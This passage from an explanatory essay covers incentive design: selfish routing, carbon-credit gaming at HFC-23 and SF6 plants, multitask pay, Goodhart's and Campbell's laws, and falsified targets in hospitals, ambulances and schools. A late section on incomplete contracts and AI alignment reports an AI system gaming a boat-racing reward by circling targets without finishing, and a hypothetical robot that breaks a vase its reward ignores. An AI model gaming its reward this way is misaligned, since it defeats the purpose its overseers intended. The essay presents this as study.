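which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then spend an hour on the first road and half spend 30 minutes on the second, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Nobody loses from the planner's arrangement, so the selfish outcome isn't even Pareto efficient. The theorem doesn't apply because each driver on the narrow road slows down all the others, which is an externality.

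In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) asked how much worse this could get in other networks. They assumed that each user is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the fastest route available, given the congestion the others cause, and that the delay on a road depends only on the traffic on that road. If every delay has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on the road and a and b are at least zero, the total travel time is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible, whatever the size or layout of the network, and two roads are enough to reach that limit.

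A later proof takes only a few lines. It holds the delay on every road at its selfish level. All drivers are already on their fastest routes at those delays, so rerouting them in the optimal pattern can't reduce the total travel time. If S is the selfish total and T is the true optimal total, then the optimal pattern's total at the fixed delays is at least S. It can exceed T only because of roads that carry more selfish traffic (f) than optimal traffic (g), and each of these roads adds a(f − g)g. This amount is largest when g is half of f, where it equals af²/4, at most a quarter of the time that selfish drivers spend on the road. So S is at most T + S/4, and therefore at most 4/3 of T.

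This is an unusually strong adequacy result. If its assumptions hold, a town that will tolerate a third more travel time than the optimum could leave its drivers alone without counting any cars.

The assumption that delay rises in a straight line with traffic matters most, because real roads slow down sharply near capacity. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, it has almost no delay until it is nearly full. The ratio then rises to about 3.5. With x¹⁰⁰ it is about 18, and it keeps growing without limit as the exponent increases. Having a few large users instead of many tiny ones also raises the worst case for straight-line delays to 2.5.

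In a set of lecture slides, Roughgarden (2009) raised another objection, that the bound assumes drivers reach an equilibrium. He also gave a more encouraging result for networks with spare capacity. If each link behaves like a simple queue, with a delay of 1 ÷ (capacity − traffic), and a fraction β of its capacity stays unused, the delay from selfish routing is at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times the optimum, whatever the network's size or layout. He concluded that 10% spare capacity is enough for near-optimal routing. At 10%, however, the formula allows delays of up to 2.1 times the optimum, which is too loose to show that routing is near-optimal, though most networks should do better than the worst case. At 50% spare capacity, the limit is 1.2 times the optimum.

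A designer can also make some roads less attractive. A toll worth half an hour on Pigou's narrow road would make drivers split evenly, since 30 minutes plus the toll then equals an hour on the other road. Average travel time falls to 3/4 of an hour. But each driver's time and toll still add up to the equivalent of an hour, so drivers gain only if the town gives them the money back or spends it on something they want. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* describes another remedy, which is to slow some links deliberately. Even counting the added delay, this can bring the worst-case ratio below 4/3.

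In all of these results, the goal is to reduce total travel time, so a minute's delay to an ambulance counts the same as a minute's delay to a shopper. The results also assume that the designer can measure total travel time.

### A market that paid for waste

Governments faced that measurement problem when they tried to create a market in greenhouse gas cuts. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions but could meet them partly by paying for cuts elsewhere. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that it prevented, and whoever bought the credit could emit one tonne more. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits for projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation did so for projects in countries with their own limits.

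The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics such as Teflon. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, a factory could spend less than €11,700 burning a tonne of HFC-23 and earn about €280,000 from the credits.

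The market was extremely effective at finding cheap emissions cuts. According to the UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, 22 HFC-23 projects had earned 52% of all credits issued under the CDM by mid-2010. (The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, whose bodies ran the scheme.) But the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself, so a factory could profit by making more HFC-23 waste to burn.

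The scheme's designers had anticipated this and limited the HCFC-22 production that could earn credits to each plant's highest yearly output between 2000 and 2004. They also limited the credited waste rate (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22) to the plant's lowest yearly rate in the same period or 3%, whichever was lower. Monitoring reports showed that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their production limit, two produced less than the limit, and six produced more.

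Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main factor determining how much HCFC-22 they made. However, the UNFCCC panel noted that the average waste rate seemed to be falling, and that waste costs plants money because it uses up fluorine. Still, one plant had averaged a waste rate of 1.1% over five months. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 would earn about 1.3 million credits at that rate and 3.5 million at the 3% cap, so the caps still allowed credits for a lot of waste that a well-run plant could avoid.

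Plants at two Russian chemical sites generated far more waste gas when no caps applied. Both sites made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Making SF6 releases some of it as waste. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports Schneider and Kollmuss's analysis of the four plants there. Three of them had at first used the CDM's safeguards. In June 2011, when a credit still sold for more than €10, the projects dropped these safeguards retroactively from January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases jumped to unprecedented levels. The fourth plant, which never had safeguards, also reported far more waste than before. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate rather than higher production.

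Waste SF6 at the Perm site was 2% of useful output before the plant could earn carbon credits and later reached 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued for periods without safeguards.

The timing makes it hard to believe the increase was an accident. It is less clear how much of the extra gas existed. In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced. The SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory had recorded only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before they began. Auditors didn't catch any of this. One firm confirmed project documents that described some HFC-23 as already being burned before the projects started,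 and a second firm later confirmed revised documents that described none.

If the factories did burn the extra gas, the gas did no direct harm to the climate. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the damage came from the credits. A country that bought one could emit an extra tonne, on the assumption that Russia had emitted a tonne less than it otherwise would have. As a safeguard against false credits, Joint Implementation required the host country to give up one unit of its own emissions allowance for each credit. But Russian industry had collapsed after the fall of the Soviet Union, so Russia had more allowances than it needed and lost nothing by giving them up. The host country could also approve its own projects, and 97% of all Joint Implementation credits came from projects without international oversight.

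### What the rule changes fixed

The CDM's board suspended its HFC-23 crediting method in November 2010, but at the same meeting it allowed 12 projects to receive credits it had been reviewing (UNFCCC, *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights*, 2010). The following May, the campaign group CDM Watch (2011) reported that a draft revision would lower the cap on the waste rate from 3% to either 1% or 1.4%. The board adopted a stricter method in November 2011 (UNFCCC, *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). EIA, another campaign group, said in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* that the new method would cut credits by two-thirds, but complained that existing projects could keep using the old rules until their current crediting periods ended.

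The European Union went further in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011), which banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from January 2013, with a few months' grace for earlier cuts. One of the European Commission's reasons was that the credits encouraged continued production of HCFC-22, which countries had agreed to phase out for most uses because it damages the ozone layer. The Commission issued the ban in June 2011, the same month the Russian projects dropped their safeguards. The ban didn't cover SF6.

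In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) make a serious case that the CDM projects, at least, did less damage than their reputation suggests. They note that a cap can give a plant too few credits as well as too many. Suppose the cap allows 80 credits. A plant that would have emitted 60 units without the scheme gets 20 false credits, while one that would have emitted 100 but burns all of it makes 20 units of cuts that earn no credits. The paper finds that the two errors probably came close to cancelling out across 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. This finding depends on estimates of what the plants would have emitted without the CDM, which nobody could observe, and it doesn't vindicate the Russian projects. But it means that evidence of plants gaming the rules isn't enough to show that the scheme raised emissions overall.

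Even if they are right, the scheme was poor value for money. Munnings and colleagues estimate that the equipment cost about $13.6 million per plant, plus about $35,000 a year to run. One of the Chinese projects expected 10.4 million credits a year, worth over €100 million at €10 each. Judged by tonnes of emissions prevented per euro, the market was inadequate in Yudkowsky's sense, because paying for the incinerators directly would have achieved the same cuts for a small fraction of the money.

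Governments have since moved from paying for destruction to requiring it. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has obliged its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. That hasn't solved the measurement problem. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates from atmospheric measurements that the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of 17,300 in 2019 but still five times the emissions reported for 2021. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2026) finds that the gap between observed and reported emissions has narrowed from 15,000 tonnes a year to between 11,000 and 12,500. Some countries or factories are evidently still destroying less gas than the official figures imply.

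### Bankruptcy as an outside check

The HFC-23 credits were an artificial product, and ordinary companies may be harder to fool. Inside a company, people plan and give orders rather than trade, and they rely on internal measures such as sales targets, which may be badly chosen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that bankruptcy corrects these measures from outside, because a firm whose costs exceed its income for long enough will close, however good its internal reports look. He describes the company's internal planning as a fast, sophisticated optimisation process that may optimise for the wrong thing. It runs inside a slow, wasteful one that depends on whether the firm actually survives.

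The outer process gives very little information. A company makes millions of decisions over many years and gets a single bit of feedback on all of them, which is whether it goes bankrupt. Its owners can't tell from bankruptcy alone whether they hired the wrong accountant or chose the wrong city. Someone would have to compare many companies to see which decisions tend to go with survival.

Branwen also explains why this doesn't produce steadily better firms, as natural selection can produce better-adapted animals. Firms vary and some fail, but they don't reproduce. A successful company can't reliably pass on whatever made it successful to a new division, and large differences in efficiency between companies last for a long time. If he is right, bankruptcy mainly enforces a minimum standard. It removes firms that can't cover their costs, but we can infer little from it about how far the survivors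 are from the best attainable.

Bankruptcy also depends only on whether a firm's income covers the costs it has to pay, so it does not protect people whom the firm harms without paying them. It may even favour the more harmful firm. The UNFCCC panel worried that old HCFC-22 plants, supported by credits, might take business from newer plants that produced less waste and cost less to run.

Slow or irreversible losses are a further problem. Suppose a mining company worth $50 million saves $2 million a year by building a weak dam, which has a 1% chance each year of collapsing and doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, five times the saving. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is only about $500,000 a year, and the weak dam is profitable for them. There is a 90% chance that it will stand for ten years, during which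 the company can undercut careful rivals and perhaps drive them out of business. If the dam fails, bankruptcy punishes the right firm, but it leaves at least $950 million of damage unpaid and can't undo any deaths downstream.

A government could require the company to insure itself for the full $1 billion. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $10 million a year for the weak dam, so building it would no longer be profitable. However, the insurer would have to estimate the 1% risk of failure from the dam's design and from inspections, because bankruptcies would reveal which dams were weak only after they had flooded the valleys below.

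## When do an institution's rewards serve its purpose?

Universities, public hospitals and regulators rarely go bankrupt, so what they produce depends largely on what earns their staff money, promotion and respect. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately crude model of medical research, in which every project needs an academic to do it and a grantmaker to fund it.

The academics want citations, and as a group they will take any visible opportunity to earn at least 2 per day of work, such as a 40-day project that would bring in 80. A typical academic might earn only 10 citations a year, but an opportunity this good won't last, because somebody will notice it and take it.

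Suppose the grantmakers care only about health, and will pay for anything that produces a quality-adjusted life year (QALY, the equivalent of one year in full health) for $100 or less. Academics still won't take on a project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar if it would earn them few citations. But if one academic cares more about patients than citations, she can propose the project and a grantmaker will fund it. The field is then adequate at 1,000 QALYs per dollar, in Yudkowsky's looser sense that nobody is ignoring an obvious opportunity that good. A second such academic can take the next project on the list, which might produce 500 QALYs per dollar.

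Suppose instead that the grantmakers want prestige, such as a newspaper story that mentions them alongside Stephen Hawking. A project that would produce 100 QALYs per dollar, but neither citations nor prestige, then needs both an altruistic academic and an altruistic grantmaker. Without the other, the academic can't find anyone to pay her and the grantmaker can't find a qualified academic willing to do the work. If 1% of academics and 1% of grantmakers are altruists, and they meet at random, only 1 in 10,000 meetings is between two altruists.

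Real altruists can look for each other instead of meeting at random. A rich enough grantmaker could also repair both sides alone by paying academics for the damage to their careers. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that individuals who aren't billionaires usually can't fix grossly inadequate systems. He also concedes that the model is too optimistic in assuming that every project with enough citations and prestige gets done, since nothing matches academics with grantmakers as efficiently as a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers.

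### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Decision-makers may not be the ones who benefit, they may be unable to learn what others know, or everyone may be stuck in an equilibrium worse than one they could have reached together.

His main example concerns infants who can't digest food and need feeding through a vein. From 1961 the fat in the standard American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these infants developed liver damage. Boston Children's Hospital tried fish oil on 42 infants whose livers were already damaged, and 4 of them died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 infants on soybean oil. The 49 were earlier patients, not a randomly chosen control group, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. As late as 2016, an American doctor still needed a special permit for each child to use fish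 oil. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for such infants in 2018.

The people who could have changed this sooner had little to gain. A large trial might have settled the question, but journals and universities give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery. A researcher who spends years confirming someone else's result therefore does little for her career. An official can expect public blame for approving a harmful product, but few people will hear of the infants who died waiting for a better one.

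A doctor who knew about the fish oil could have raised the alarm, but so could hundreds of people who were mistaken, and most listeners couldn't have told the difference. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American word for a car with hidden faults. If a sound used car is worth $10,000 but buyers can't tell whether it is sound, they may offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then decide not to sell, which leaves a higher proportion of bad cars on the market, so buyers lower their offers again.

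Yudkowsky's example of a bad equilibrium is Craigslist, an American website for classified advertisements that doesn't let buyers and sellers rate each other. Its users might all prefer a rival site with ratings, but the first to move there would find nobody to trade with. Prestigious scientific journals persist for a similar reason. Scientists publish in them because universities hire people who do, and a scientist who stops on her own damages her career without changing the system.

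These causes call for different remedies. If decision-makers gain nothing from good results, somebody can pay them for those results. If a buyer can't trust the seller, an inspection or a warranty may help. Users can leave a bad equilibrium only if enough of them move at once. But the scheme classifies failures better than it predicts them. Yudkowsky calls his three groups somewhat arbitrary, and he admits that he fits ordinary irrationality into the group about information only by sleight of hand.

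### Paying for one task out of two

Paying people for good results requires a measure of them, and most measures cover only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse what happens to the unmeasured part, beginning with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

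Both sides can be right, because a bonus affects how hard people work and also how they divide their time. To isolate the second effect, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a contractor who is renovating a house. The owner can observe whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to her. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours, say 40 a week, and doesn't mind how he divides them.

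If the owner pays the contractor a fixed wage, he works his 40 hours and divides them as she asks, since he has no reason not to. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra money, so he spends all his time on it and the job is worthless. Penalising speed would make him neglect the schedule altogether. The best payment is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the owner can measure punctuality and the contractor would respond strongly to a reward for it.

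The result is so extreme because an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the worker isn't worried about risk, it comes to

best bonus = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × displacement)

Both values are for one extra hour of work, and displacement is how many hours of unmeasured work are lost for each extra hour of measured work. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 12. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − (0.5 × 12) = 4. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −2, which is a penalty for high scores. But teachers can easily lower scores on purpose to avoid a penalty, so the school should set the bonus at zero.

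Displacement can also be negative. If problem-solving is easier to teach to pupils who know their multiplication tables, rewarding teachers for teaching the tables encourages them to teach both, and the best bonus is above 10. Much of the dispute about paying teachers by results therefore depends on the factual question of whether teaching basic skills makes the other parts of the job harder or easier.

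An institution can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, then pay only the first worker by results. An employer who can't measure someone's work well can forbid competing activities during working hours instead of paying a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite several patterns that fit the theory. Contracts for commercial buildings often include bonuses or penalties for timing, but contracts for home renovation rarely do, and commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality. Owners of McDonald's and Burger King franchises paid at most 10% of sales to the parent company, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus. The owners would bear the cost if they let a restaurant decline, so it was less dangerous to reward them strongly for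 sales. These patterns are only suggestive because other explanations are possible. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people often change their minds during home renovations, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

Bonuses can work well when they reward a measure that covers most of the job. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites economist Edward Lazear's study of a company that installed car windscreens. When the company replaced hourly wages with a payment per windscreen, output per worker rose by 44%. Some of the gain came from existing workers installing more, and some from the company attracting and keeping faster workers.

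Gibbons contrasts this with companies whose measures were easier to exploit. Managers at the food company Heinz received a bonus only if their division's earnings had risen since the previous year, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid in advance for services. Sears, an American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs. The mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and California prepared to close all the shops in the state.

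### How much can a distorted measure achieve?

A bonus is useless in the contractor's case, but it worked well for the windscreen company. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) offers a way to place other measures between these extremes. It describes a measure by its distortion, which is how far the work it rewards differs from the work the employer wants, and by its risk, which reflects how much the result depends on luck. Gibbons analyses the effect of distortion, leaving luck out.

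Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into basic skills and a₂ into problem-solving. The school values the result at 3a₁ + 4a₂, so its weights are f = (3, 4). The test measures only basic skills, so its weights are g = (1, 0). The burden of effort on the teacher is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit burdens her more than the one before. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus of b for each point on the test.

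She earns b for each unit of effort on basic skills and nothing for problem-solving. She therefore increases a₁ until the next unit would cost her more than b, which happens at a₁ = b, and leaves a₂ at zero. The total gain to the school and the teacher is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort:

total gain = 3b − ½b²

The total gain is highest at b = 3, where it equals 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. With a larger bonus, the last units of effort cost the teacher more than they are worth to the school. The gain falls to zero at b = 6, and a bonus above 6 is worse than none. The salary doesn't affect the total gain, only how the teacher and the school share it.

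If the school could pay for everything it valued, the teacher would choose a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 4. The value would be 25 and the cost 12.5, for a total gain of 12.5. The best bonus based on the test achieves only 36% of that gain.

This percentage is the square of the cosine of the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows on a graph. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here f has length 5 and g has length 1, so the cosine is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 1) = 0.6, and its square is 0.36. Baker proposed using the cosine to gauge how well a performance measure matches the goal. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that its square is the share of the attainable gain that the best bonus achieves when luck plays no part.

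A crude measure can do very well if it covers the whole job. A test that gives both skills equal weight, g = (1, 1), has the wrong weights, but its squared cosine is 49/50, so with the best bonus, 3.5, it achieves 98% of the possible gain. Making sure that the test includes problem-solving is therefore much more useful than deciding whether it deserves a weight of 4 or 5. The scale of the test doesn't matter, because if each unit of effort earned 10 points instead of 1, the school could divide the bonus by 10 and get the same result.

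A measure's past correlation with a goal is a poor guide to its value as a target. Gibbons gives the example of a company's share price and the yearly earnings of one of its divisions. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be closely correlated. But a manager whose bonus depends on yearly earnings has a reason to cut research that would pay off later.

One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes effort on one task doesn't make the other easier or harder. It also assumes the teacher does no problem-solving without a reward, so the bonus can't draw her away from it. If she already teaches problem-solving out of interest, and the two tasks compete for her time, a bonus well below 6 can do harm. When the tasks support each other, the calculation underestimates the gain from a bonus. In one of Budde's examples, only one of two tasks is valuable but the measure rewards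 both equally. The squared cosine is 50%, but the best bonus achieves 75% of the possible gain because each task makes the other easier.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often summarise these problems in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

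Suppose an economist finds that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in bank accounts. If the government then limits bank deposits to control spending, banks and their customers have a reason to move funds into forms that the limit doesn't cover, and deposits stop predicting spending. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the original pattern can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions of the time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people have since interpreted Goodhart's law much more broadly.

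The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about social programmes in the same decade. According to his law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, during a drive to reduce crime under President Nixon, police in Washington began to record more thefts as worth less than $50, which kept them out of the main crime figures.

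Campbell's law therefore covers two kinds of damage. The numbers can become less accurate while the work stays the same, as when the police wrote down lower values. The work can also get worse, as when a teacher drops problem-solving to drill for a test. Goodhart's law is about a statistical relationship breaking down, which can happen without either kind of damage. If a bonus leads teachers to improve students' basic skills and changes nothing else, scores rise because students have learned more, but students who score 70 are now, on average, worse at problem-solving than those who scored 70 before the bonus.

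*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) applies the idea to the algorithms that lenders use to score borrowers. Borrowers can spend money or effort to change the information that determines their score. Statisticians who ignore that money and effort choose scoring formulas that are worse for society than the best available.

Neither Goodhart nor Campbell said how large the damage would be. A regularity can "tend to collapse" even when the target does far more good than harm, so estimating the damage requires looking at what happened in particular cases.

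### Hospitals, ambulances and schools

One of the best cases for targets comes from English hospitals. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times for planned operations and shortened them step by step. It published each hospital's results, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs, so critics called the policy "targets and terror". Scotland had a very similar public health service but didn't adopt the policy.

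In 2008 the economist Carol Propper and three colleagues reported that the share of waiting-list patients who had waited a long time fell in England relative to Scotland. The fall appeared in both published and unpublished data, though its size differed. In 2010 they looked for the damage that multitask theory predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

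This is good evidence that a strong reward for one measured result doesn't always ruin the rest. Its main limitation is that Propper and her colleagues could check only what somebody had recorded. Their data would probably not have shown whether surgeons spent less time explaining operations. The comparison is also valid only if waiting times in England and Scotland would have moved in parallel without the policy. Propper and her colleagues suggest that targets may work when people broadly agree that performance needs to improve, and few people in the health service favoured long waits.

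English ambulance services also had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that response times improved dramatically once the target counted towards the services' published ratings. But they also described an inspection which found that staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them below eight minutes.

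The services could also change what they measured. They started the clock at different points in a call, and the share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real. A service may have both become faster and falsified its records, and the published percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

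The target also had a sharp cut-off, which causes problems even when response times are recorded honestly. If an ambulance can't arrive within eight minutes, the service gets no credit for getting it there in nine instead of twenty. Gibbons describes the same fault in pay schemes with a single hurdle, where a worker who has already cleared it has no further reason to try.

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect teachers who changed or supplied pupils' test answers, and in 2003 they published results from Chicago's elementary schools in the 1990s. They looked for classes with two unusual features. One was a large jump in scores followed by a poor result the next year, since pupils who haven't learnt anything can't keep up the gain. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions near the end of the test.

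Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year, and that cheating became more common when more depended on the scores. The city later let them choose classes to retest under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, but barely fell in those that had improved quickly without suspicious answers. This suggests that their method of detecting cheating could distinguish it from good teaching.

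If only 5% of classrooms cheat, falsification alone doesn't make the scores useless. But honest gains can be narrow. In a 2005 study of the same city, Jacob found that scores rose sharply on the test with consequences, without a comparable rise on a state test with few. Teachers also shifted effort away from lower-stakes subjects, such as science and social studies. These results are much closer than the hospital results to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted.

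One important difference between these cases is who produced the number and how easily they could change it without doing the work. Baker's approach can show how much this matters if we add a third task, falsifying the results, which raises the test score by as much as real teaching does but is worth nothing to the school. The weights become f = (3, 4, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). If falsifying takes as much effort as teaching, the teacher does equal amounts of both. The best bonus drops from 3 to 1.5 and achieves 18% of the possible gain instead of 36%.

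If audits make each amount of falsification ten times as costly to her, the best bonus rises to about 2.7 and achieves about 33% of the possible gain, which is most of what the school could get if falsification were impossible. Credible audits therefore make stronger rewards worth paying, provided the auditors have a reason to look. But they don't reduce the larger loss, which comes from leaving problem-solving out of the test.

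### What fills the gaps in a contract

A doctor who has to meet a waiting-time target also has duties that the target doesn't cover, such as not sending patients home too early. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) examines where such duties come from and whether an AI system trained on a reward has anything equivalent.

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party will receive for every possible action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are almost never complete, because people can't foresee every circumstance, and writing down even those they do foresee would cost too much. Courts also can't verify some facts. The parties may prefer to settle a point later, when they know more, and one of them may keep quiet about a problem because raising it would weaken her position.

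Even a simple contract has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, but neither party expects the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After it learns a route in the empty room, someone places a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract paid by the box and didn't mention vases would walk around it.

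The person does this because her contract includes unwritten terms. If she breaks the vase, a court might order her to pay for it, her employer might dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Since both sides expect these consequences, the employer needn't list every object in the room. She is also protected, because no reasonable court would expect her to carry boxes after her employer had locked her out.

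Employers can use their own judgement to reward work that no formula can measure. Gibbons reports that at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece, about half of workers' pay was a bonus that depended on their supervisors' opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A court couldn't easily check whether the company had awarded the bonus fairly, so such arrangements last only if both sides value their reputation more than what they could gain by breaking their word.

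A reward function, the rule that sets a system's reward, has none of this support, and anything it leaves out has no effect on the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention an OpenAI experiment in which a system learned to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, which the boat earned by hitting targets along the course. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. A human player who had agreed to race would have known that this meant trying to finish.

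A separate penalty for each kind of damage would repeat the original problem, since the designers would have to foresee everything that could go wrong. A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings would also fail, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, the robot should probably knock the vase over if that is the only way to arrive in time. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover.

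Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will therefore need to learn which actions the people around them would condemn, and to count the prospect of condemnation against an action. The learning now looks much easier, because most language models trained on large amounts of human writing can explain why a removal worker shouldn't break a vase. But a system can know that people would object to an action and still take it, as the ambulance staff presumably did when they altered their records.

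Relying on a community's disapproval also reproduces the community's faults. People sometimes condemn harmless behaviour and tolerate harmful behaviour, and they can't condemn what they don't know about. If every mechanic in a repair shop recommends unnecessary work, a new mechanic who follows the local norms will learn to do the same.

Economists also address incomplete contracts by giving the worker a stake in the whole result. A contractor who owns his business has a reason to avoid breaking vases even if nobody mentions them, because he would lose customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest doing something similar for a program that labels photographs on a social network. Its designers could reward it for the network's size and advertising income as well as for accurate labels, and penalise it for bad publicity. When Google's software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas,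 the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures.

A wider reward of this kind covers more of what people care about, just as a test of both skills covers more than a test of one. It still leaves out harm that doesn't affect the company, like the flooding that the owners of the weak dam could ignore. The contractor keeps worrying about his customers for as long as he runs the business, but a finished model earns no income and pays no damages, so its designers have to make it careful during training. The reward they use to do that may also leave out something people care about, like the vase.

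## Can incentives alone tell us whether a system works?

Finding out what an institution achieves can take years, and often nobody has collected the data, so people judge many institutions by their incentives. For example, if nobody at a hospital would gain from trying a cheap new treatment, they infer that the hospital probably hasn't tried it. An adequacy argument is an inference of this kind, from a system's incentives to whether it has done a particular useful thing.

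### From rarity to a verdict

One blogger condensed the case for reasoning this way into five short points, which start from the same kind of counting as Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation. If you shake a box of gears, nearly every way they can land is a heap. Very few are machines that do anything, and fewer still are machines you would want to own. Applied to an institution, the argument goes roughly like this:

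1. Very few of the possible arrangements of people, rules and money would achieve a given useful result.
2. So an arrangement probably doesn't achieve it unless some process selects for arrangements that do.
3. No such process is at work here. Nobody profits from the result, loses their job for missing it, or makes it happen in some other way.
4. So this arrangement probably doesn't achieve it.

The blogger gives the example of a news presenter whom viewers treat as an authority. Nobody fires her when she gets a prediction wrong, so we have no reason to expect her predictions to be accurate.

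Incentives can also give us reason to think a system works. If many capable people would gain from doing something, are free to try, and quickly learn whether they have succeeded, then somebody has probably done it. Yudkowsky's best example is the price of one large company's shares relative to another's over the next few months. Thousands of people can trade on any error they spot without anyone's permission. If your uncle triples his money on a share and credits his own skill, Yudkowsky would sooner believe he was lucky or took a hidden risk.

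The first premise is true of gears thrown together at random, but hospital founders copy other hospitals, most of which work tolerably well. The relevant comparison is with the plans that people would seriously consider, and a fair share of those might succeed.

The third premise is hard to establish, because failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. The presenter may check her facts because her friends tease her about her mistakes, and nurses may wash their hands out of habit and conscience. Someone who looked only at how they are paid would miss these motives.

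The second premise also has apparent exceptions. Willow bark contains a painkiller, though nothing shaped the tree to relieve human headaches. A defender could reply that people picked willow out of many useless plants, which is a kind of selection. But they can say this only because we already know that willow bark works, and an adequacy argument is meant to judge whether something works before we know.

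### How often would the rule be wrong?

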